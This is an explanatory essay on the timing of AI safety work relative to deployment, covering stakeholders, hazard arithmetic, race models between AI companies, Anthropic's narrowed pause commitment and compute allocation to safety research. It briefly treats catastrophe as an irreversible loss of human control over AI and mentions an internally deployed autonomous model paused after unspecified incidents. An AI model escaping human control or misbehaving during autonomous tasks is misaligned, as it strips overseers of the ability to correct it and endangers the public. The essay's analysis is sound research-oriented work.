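# Who Gains When AI Safety Work Comes Before or After Deployment

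## What can come first, and who is affected

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A company that builds such systems has to choose whether to do this work before anyone uses a system, while people are using it, or after something has gone wrong. Releasing a system early lets users benefit from it sooner, but also exposes people to its faults sooner, sometimes including people who never chose to use it. Releasing it later gives the company time to find those faults, but makes everyone wait, including people the system would have helped.

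Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Alignment work tries to make them act as their developers and users intend. It is one part of safety work, which also includes testing, security and protection against misuse. Capability research and safety work use the same scarce chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a company's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research therefore leaves fewer chips for the other two uses, even when it delays no release.

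Deployment means putting a system to use, and public deployment means releasing it to outsiders. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, defines internal deployment as use inside the company that built the system, either as a stage before release or for the system's whole life. OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* When a public product misbehaves, outsiders notice and the company often responds. Internal use produces no such signal, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). However, California's law SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal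 use.

"Before deployment" is therefore ambiguous. Any safety work OpenAI did on GPT-4 in those six months came before deployment for the public but during deployment for the staff.

### Three orders

Some of the safety work on ChatGPT has come before release. OpenAI gave METR, an independent testing organisation, four weeks of access to the GPT-5 model before releasing it on 7 August 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, found no recent model with a longer documented testing period. Four weeks is about the same as the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as a suitable minimum for most such tests. Testing at this stage can change what a company releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to their 2025 models because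 tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Safety work can also happen while a model is in use. OpenAI, for example, was internally using a new model that works by itself for hours on long tasks, but paused it after incidents. Engineers turned the failures into new tests, rebuilt the monitoring around whole sequences of actions, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in the product. Outsiders sometimes take part at this stage. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a few of the company's customers try a model on their real workloads some days before launch, partly to find out where it breaks.

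Deployment comes first when, for example, a company releases an app that generates pictures, some users make fake nude images of people they know, and the company then adds a filter. Bengio and colleagues confirm that people misuse AI to make intimate images without consent, as well as for fraud and blackmail, though nobody has good data on how often.

Most products mix these orders, since a company that tests before release will usually keep monitoring and patching afterwards. It still matters how much safety work the company leaves until after release, and whether that work comes soon enough. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly suggests, as a rule of thumb, assessing the risk before deployment and being ready to intervene afterwards if harm would spread widely, be hard to reverse, and leave little time to act. For example, a filter added after release can block new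 fake pictures, but it does little for someone whose picture has already gone round a school.

### Who is affected

The developer and its investors earn money from a release and lose it during a delay. Rivals, the other companies building similar systems, can get ahead when one company delays. Customers, often businesses, pay for access, though individual users may pay nothing. Third parties, such as the people in the fake pictures, neither build nor use the system, but it can harm or help them.

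Late adopters get the technology long after others. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Late adopters can benefit when developers fix faults that earlier users found. But a cyberattack can reach a country where few people use AI just as quickly as one where most do, so for some dangers a late adopter is a third party. People not yet born, the last group, have no say in the decision, and an irreversible catastrophe would affect them all.

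Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people in any decision about risk into three roles, which can overlap: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit, and those who decide. Sequencing needs one more, because waiting has a cost of its own. That gives four questions to ask of any order:

- Who receives the benefit sooner?
- Who carries the danger?
- Who pays for waiting?
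- Who decides?

For the picture app, the company and its users benefit sooner, and the people in the pictures face much of the danger. The company decided when to release it, and waiting would have meant fewer sales for the company and less fun for its users.

Economists call this kind of gap an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes it. People have little reason to limit costs they do not bear.

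The same gap exists between AI companies. A second paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models companies that compete to arrive first, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and Gan calls the rest the hazard externality. Even a pace chosen to suit all the companies jointly ignores losses to everyone else and gains to customers, so it could be too fast or too slow for the public.

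### What 272 experts judged

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is most vulnerable to AI's risks and who is most responsible for addressing them. These are close to two of the four questions. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For the main ratings, experts judged only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

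On a five-point scale, AI users and "affected stakeholders" (the public, consumers, employees subject to AI decisions) received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically received 3 or 4, and the companies that supply chips, cloud services and data mostly received 2. For responsibility, developers of general-purpose AI received 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 on most of them, while affected stakeholders received 2 or 3.

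A similar split exists outside AI. Airline passengers are vulnerable to aircraft failures, and engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and similar industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the responsible parties, and that AI has few comparable mechanisms so far. Competition between developers makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down for safety puts itself at a disadvantage while society at large gets the benefit.

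The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, they put five above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, and the estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6 to 7 percent.

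There are several reasons to treat these percentages with caution. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. The threshold of $100 billion in losses is also lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests. Finally, each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" efforts would be.

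The findings on vulnerability look more reliable than those on responsibility, since the experts agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable. Responsibility is partly a moral judgment, which more data would not settle. Neither set of findings covers everyone on the list above, because the study considered seven types of actor over five years and nobody rated people not yet born.

### Hazard, and what delay does to it

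A forecast like "21.5 percent by 2030" gives a total for a whole period. To see what delay does, it helps to break the total into months. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

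where e is about 2.718. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. Then H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The answer is a little below 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if the earlier months passed safely.

The difference grows with the danger. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving H would lower the probability to 50 percent, rather than to 37.5 percent, which is half of 75. The 75 percent figure is a judgment, not a measurement, and Gan uses it only to set the model's scale.

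Hazard comes from two sources, and delay affects them differently. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, so it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and it generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For AI, state risk is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, where each month brings another chance for something to go wrong. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows.

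Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing system carries a hazard of 0.005 a month and that the move to its successor adds 0.06 in total. If the move takes a year, H is 12 × 0.005 + 0.06 = 0.12, which gives the same 11 percent probability as before. If it takes two years, the first term doubles and the second stays the same, so H rises to 0.18 and the probability to about 16 percent.

So far delay only makes things worse. What can reverse this is safety research done during the extra time. In Gan's model of competing companies, the hazard at any moment is

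λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the most advanced system, and dF/dt is the speed at which it rises. h(F) is the state hazard, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The step term, added up over time, depends only on how far F has moved, so slowing down does not change it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. In the invented example, the two-year route becomes safer if the knowledge gained from going slowly cuts its total hazard by more than a third. During a complete pause in capability research, the step hazard stops, while the state hazard continues but falls as knowledge grows.

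In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard of every later system to about 36 percent of what it would have been, which would make a year's delay look very attractive. But Gan fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's judgments and says nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Delay also prolongs dangers unrelated to AI, such as diseases that a better system might help cure, and the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

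The idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive is older than this arithmetic. Bostrom named it differential technological development in 2002. He thought some people would probably evade a ban on any technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence the speed and order in which technologies arrived. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others, so that vaccines and antiviral drugs, for example, arrive before biological weapons.

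Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other threats. This treats the danger of superintelligence as a step risk of fixed size. If safety research can reduce that risk before superintelligence arrives, hurrying gives up some of the reduction.

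## Why developers gain by moving first

The first company to release a new kind of AI system can win customers who later find it hard to switch. It can also hire scarce researchers and buy scarce chips before its rivals do. Safety work takes time, so a company loses more by doing it before release when these advantages are large, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers do little to correct this, because most cannot judge how safe a complex model is.

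Going second has advantages too. A later company can copy research that the leader paid for, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues concede that late movers may often do better overall, in which case companies would have less reason to cut corners. Leads in AI can also be short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But short leads do not end a race, because a company that can lose first place within months has to keep hurrying to keep it.

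Formal models of the problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In the most detailed recent model, Gan tries to work out how much of competing companies' hurry comes from the race itself.

### Three companies and a prize

The model covers the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which runs from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms human experts. Gan calls this the takeoff period. Each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A company moving at full speed uses 50 percent for capability research.

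Each company's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the speed of progress. Better models also help with the research, so the same chips achieve ten times as much at the end of the period as at the start. As a result, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months.

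Slowing down adds less time than one might expect. A company that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent arrives only 4.1 months later, after 22.1 months instead of 18, because it reaches the later stages with more chips.

At the full-speed share, one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure to the existing systems. The net reduction, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. Gan calls this the value of a month. It is smaller when the companies are already going more slowly.

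The prize in the scenario is commercial leadership, which is worth three times what a company keeps just by surviving. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

### What a company accepts to save a month

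If the three companies are level, one that arrives a month earlier can expect to end up with 2.75 percent more. Getting its money sooner adds 0.25 percent, at the model's discount rate of 3 percent a year. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33.3 to 35 percent, which adds 2.5 percent given the size of the prize.

But a company that speeds up alone also adds a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up together. It ignores the threat this poses to the other two, called the hazard externality.

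Without the prize, each company gains 0.25 percent from each month saved, so it keeps speeding up until its own third of the added hazard reaches 0.25 percent. With all three companies reasoning this way, the industry accepts 0.75 percent of added hazard for each month saved. With the prize, each company lets its third rise to 2.75 percent, and the industry accepts about 8.3 percent.

A common rule, meaning one research share that binds all three companies, works differently. If everyone arrives a month earlier, nobody's odds of winning improve, and the full hazard counts against a gain of 0.25 percent. The share that suits the companies best as a group is the one at which a month saved adds just 0.25 percent of hazard. These are the results:

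| | Common rule | Separate choices, no prize for speed | Race for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard accepted per month saved | 0.25% | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 0.06% | 0.33% | 50% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 69 months | 55 months | 18 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 6% | 12% | 75% |

The share of the risk that comes from the contest between companies depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or about nine tenths. If each company instead first had to count all the hazard its own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39 percent of the 69 points. The order matters because the two causes multiply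 each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger will run three times the risk for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the reduction.

The common rule in the table nearly halts research at first. Computing power doubles more than eleven times over 69 months, so by the end 0.06 percent of it is more than everything the company had at the start. This assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate for nearly six years while using hardly any of them for research, which is hard to believe. Gan also works out a milder rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months. Under that rule, companies use 7.7 percent of their computing power for research and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, which is much lower than 75 percent but still far above 6 percent.

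### Where the numbers come from

The model's inputs are judgments rather than estimates. Gan takes four of them from the AI Futures Project's example: the 18 months, the 75 percent, the number of companies, and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe under strict regulation. The last of these sets how fast safety research works in the model. The growth of computing power and the size of the prize are Gan's own assumptions.

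Gan also set the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, choosing a value at which the three companies would choose to spend 50 percent on research, as the scenario requires. In the model, discounting and the hazard externality explain 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and the contest accounts for the rest. But that remainder also includes the effect of anything else that makes companies hurry, such as executives thinking the danger is small.

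These results depend heavily on how dangerous full speed is. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8 percent. Racing companies accept 1.7 percent of hazard per month saved, about seven times what the common rule would allow, compared with 33 times in the 75 percent case. The contest now explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so most of the gap comes from the hazard externality.

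The fit fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, a month of delay at full speed is worth only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that companies would accept with no prize. They would then spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the chance at full speed should be higher than such general estimates because it assumes a very rapid takeoff. That seems right about the real danger, but companies act on what their managers believe. If those managers share the typical researcher's view, their speed can be explained without a prize.

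The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, which is plausible because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for it range from 9 to 18 months. Companies can still race when the fit fails. If the contest stays as strong as in the main scenario and the takeoff lasts 9 months at the 50 percent share, the companies put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

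The model accounts for the advantages of going second by varying how much a head start matters. When a head start matters half as much, companies spend 8 percent on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. When it matters twice as much, they spend the maximum of 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent. Adding companies has a similar effect, with spending rising from 11 percent with two companies to 95 percent with four. Racing is faster and more dangerous than a common rule in all these variations, and that comparison is more reliable than any of the percentages.

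### When one company slows down alone

One company could slow down on its own. In Gan's main scenario, if one of the three cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The company that slowed gives up most of its chance at the prize and would gain by speeding up again.

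Anthropic made a promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without that commitment. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, rules for risk reports and their outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company had revised it three more times by the end of May.

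Anthropic's reasons for narrowing its safety pledge closely resemble the reasoning in the race models. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

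This fits the models, but it is weak evidence for them, because a company that only wanted more revenue would have given the same reasons. Anthropic's argument also goes further than Gan's results. In every case of lone restraint that Gan reports, the chance of catastrophe falls slightly. For a lone pause to make the world less safe, the company that pauses would have to be more careful than its rivals, or able to make them more careful by staying ahead. Gan's three companies are identical, so the model can't show whether Anthropic is right.

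thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

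A company that warns about AI while racing to build it is not necessarily hypocritical. In Gan's model, each company would be better off under a common rule but races without one. But the companies in the model pursue only their own financial value, and the critics are asking Anthropic to do better than that.

### When companies can watch each other

The companies in Gan's model choose a speed once and never react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that see each other's progress and can switch to any speed from zero to one at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster that would end both companies'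 profits becomes possible, and the hazard rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Racing" means that both companies always go at full speed. Under "pacing", two level companies at the threshold advance together at the speed of safety, and a company that has fallen behind catches up first. Fudenberg and Koh ask which of these patterns is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company could gain by changing its own behaviour. The answer depends on how high the hazard of racing is, expressed as a single constant rate:

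- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A racing company gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If both companies race, each unit of capability raises their profits by α − β, so the lower limit is the profit growth they both give up by pacing. The upper limit is the larger loss to a company that slows while its rival races on. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so it gives up the full α on every unit of capability it fails to gain.

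With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9, where both patterns are possible. A company with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. So between these limits, two companies can be stuck in a race that both would like to leave, because each expects the other to keep racing.

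This makes voluntary restraint look more promising than it does in Gan's model. A company can pace for as long as its rival does and resume racing if the rival does, and in the middle range that threat can be enough to keep both pacing. Higher danger, more patient companies and faster safety progress all favour pacing. But faster safety progress does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

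The threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. But a company's best internal model is often ahead of anything the public can use, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A company that secretly goes to full speed builds up a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before the rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, roughly the time OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it, the lead would equal three months of full-speed work.

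If the danger is in the middle range and the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low and survives any delay when the danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

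Some of their assumptions make cooperation look easier than it is. They model only two companies, while Gan models three and finds that the number of companies matters. They also assume that safety improves at the same rate no matter how much anyone spends on it. In the version with hidden models, only deployed systems are dangerous, which leaves out the risks of internal use. On the other hand, they assume that companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

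### People playing the race

Both models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

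In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

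The two researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People in the 90 percent group did not play Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60 percent group, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Many people chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that participants imitated their rivals. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of the participant playing Unsafe in the next round by a factor of about 1.8. There was weaker evidence that falling behind, which gives the paper its title, made participants more likely to play Unsafe. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead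 lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was only just significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113).

These patterns are associations that the researchers found after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Every participant had a rival, so the study cannot show how people would have played without one. A setback harmed only the winner, so the game included a contest but no hazard externality. The study does support one of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, that players respond to what their rivals have just done.

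Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. The models did not share a common strategy, and some could recite the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race.

### Taking the reward away

Only two changes bring Gan's companies down to the slow, coordinated pace. One is a common rule on research shares, which several people have proposed. The other, more surprising change is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. All three then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead, and hurrying no longer helps a company win the prize. Each company's research also brings arrival forward and raises the danger for all three in the same proportion, so each company weighs earlier arrival against greater danger as a common rule would.

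Real publication falls well short of this. A company that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that withholds some of its research has a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model covers only the danger of losing control over AI, so it leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm.

So far, the companies' main joint response has been to promise to check their own work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in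 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding", but the accord has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit speed and each company still gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could help by making companies do more safety work. If every company in the model raises its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It falls no further because the companies use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With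 the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

This conclusion is deduced from the model, not observed in what the signatories have done. Gan does not model how well the audits work. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that audits might also help by letting each company see how far its rivals have got. But the companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. They have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and could exchange information then, though meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns.

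The accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law, and the White House was considering that, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Such a law would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

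## Who pays for safety work

The White House accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research. If a law did, the extra chips would have to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) works out which source is cheaper.

"Cheaper" here means that customers lose less service for the same reduction in danger. They lose something either way, because slower capability research delays better models. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show how much of the loss investors would bear.

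The scenario is again the 18-month takeoff period with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but now a regulator controls a single company. As before, full speed means 50 percent of computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, which leaves 45 percent for customers. The regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake the company. Customers may lose only a limited amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget. In the main case, Gan sets this budget, as an illustration, at 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

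### Chips from customers, chips from research

If all the extra chips for safety research come from customers, capability research stays on schedule. Safety research's share of the computing power rises from 5 to 14.77 percent, and customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so the last chips a customer gets are worth less than the first. Customers therefore lose only 11.5 percent of the value when their share is cut by more than a fifth.

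Nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning about safety by only about 36 percent. Half of the company's normal learning comes from things like studying models already in use, which needs no chips of its own, so a larger share doesn't speed it up. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Even so, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

If the regulator takes one more percentage point for safety from capability research, the takeoff period ends 0.11 months, or about three days, later. Safety researchers get the same number of chips as they would if the point came from customers, plus a little more time before each new level of capability arrives. In the main scenario, the benefit of that extra time outweighs the longer exposure to existing systems, and a point taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. If safety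 research were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, a point from customers would remove more.

The delay makes customers wait longer for better models, and they may also have to wait longer for chips. Gan assumes that capability research stops at the end of the takeoff period, which frees half of the company's computing power. If those chips can serve customers immediately, customers' share of the total rises from 45 to 95 percent, and every day of delay postpones that increase. If the chips are suitable only for training, customers' share stays at 45 percent, and they lose much less by waiting.

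Here is what one extra percentage point for safety costs and buys in each case, with lost service as a share of the takeoff period's total:

| | Taken from customers | Taken from research, freed chips can serve customers | Taken from research, freed chips cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of the takeoff period | none | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
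| Customer service lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Hazard removed per 1% of service lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

The regulator should take the chips only from customers if customers can use the freed chips later, and from both customers and research if they can't. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period. Under the square-root rule, increasing customers' share of the chips from 35.2 to 63.5 percent raises the value of service by √(63.5/35.2) − 1, or about 34 percent. If the end of the takeoff period would bring customers a bigger improvement than that, delaying it isn't worthwhile.

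Anthropic's own statements give mixed evidence on whether customers would use computing power freed from research. In the documents for its planned stock market listing, Gan notes, the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity, which suggests that customers would use it. But Anthropic also warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

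### How firm the break-even point is

The break-even point of 63.5 percent depends heavily on the square-root rule. If the value of extra service levels off faster, customers with few chips left lose more from each further cut, and it becomes better to take chips from research. Using a fourth root instead of a square root moves the break-even point to 240 percent. Customers can never have more than 100 percent of the chips, so the regulator should cut research whatever happens afterwards. If value levels off more slowly, with a power of three quarters, the break-even point is 43 percent and the chips should come from customers in both cases. Estimates of how buyers respond to price changes suggest that value levels off fast, but they cover only the short run.

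A bigger service budget also shifts the burden towards research, because customers have fewer chips left to give. Once customers may lose more than about 30 percent of their service, cutting research is worthwhile even if they can use every freed chip. These are the lowest chances of catastrophe Gan found, using schedules in which the shares change over time:

| Service customers may lose | Only customers give up chips | Research may give up chips too, freed chips can serve customers | Research may give up chips too, freed chips cannot |
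|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

With the small budget, where the chips come from hardly matters, as long as the company uses them at the right time. Gan's answer about who should pay matters only if society is willing to give up a lot of service for safety.

### Why the spending should come early

A constant safety share of 14.77 percent leaves the chance of catastrophe at 57.7 percent. Lowering it to 51 percent at the same cost to customers requires spending most of the safety budget early. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, spending most of the budget early lowers it to 14 percent.

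The simplest early schedule does almost as well. Safety research gets 25.8 percent of the computing power until the company has covered 30 percent of the capability scale, and 5 percent after that, which gives a 52.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Progress is slow at first, so the early phase lasts about 12 of the 18 months. During that phase, customers have 24.2 percent of the computing power, a little over half their usual share.

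Early safety research is more valuable because it reduces the danger in every later month. Most of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months, and a finding in month 17 helps only for the rest of that period. Early research also takes less service away from customers. The company has fewer chips and weaker models at the start, so a given share of its computing power produces less service.

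There is a reasonable case for waiting, since researchers may learn more from a dangerous system than from its harmless predecessor, and better AI could help them do the work. Gan assumes that better models give capability research a tenfold boost over the takeoff period but, in the main scenario, give safety research none. The advice would reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive. That is plausible if AI speeds up capability research tenfold.

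Lessons from early models may also stop applying to stronger ones. In a variant where knowledge partly loses its value as capability rises, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 87 percent at full speed to 77 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent. All the main results also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for instance because an AI still under control helps to align its successors. If the final system instead remains as dangerous as before, except as far as safety research reduces the danger, the same safety share leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, so extra spending during those 18 months would achieve almost nothing by itself.

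### What a regulator can promise

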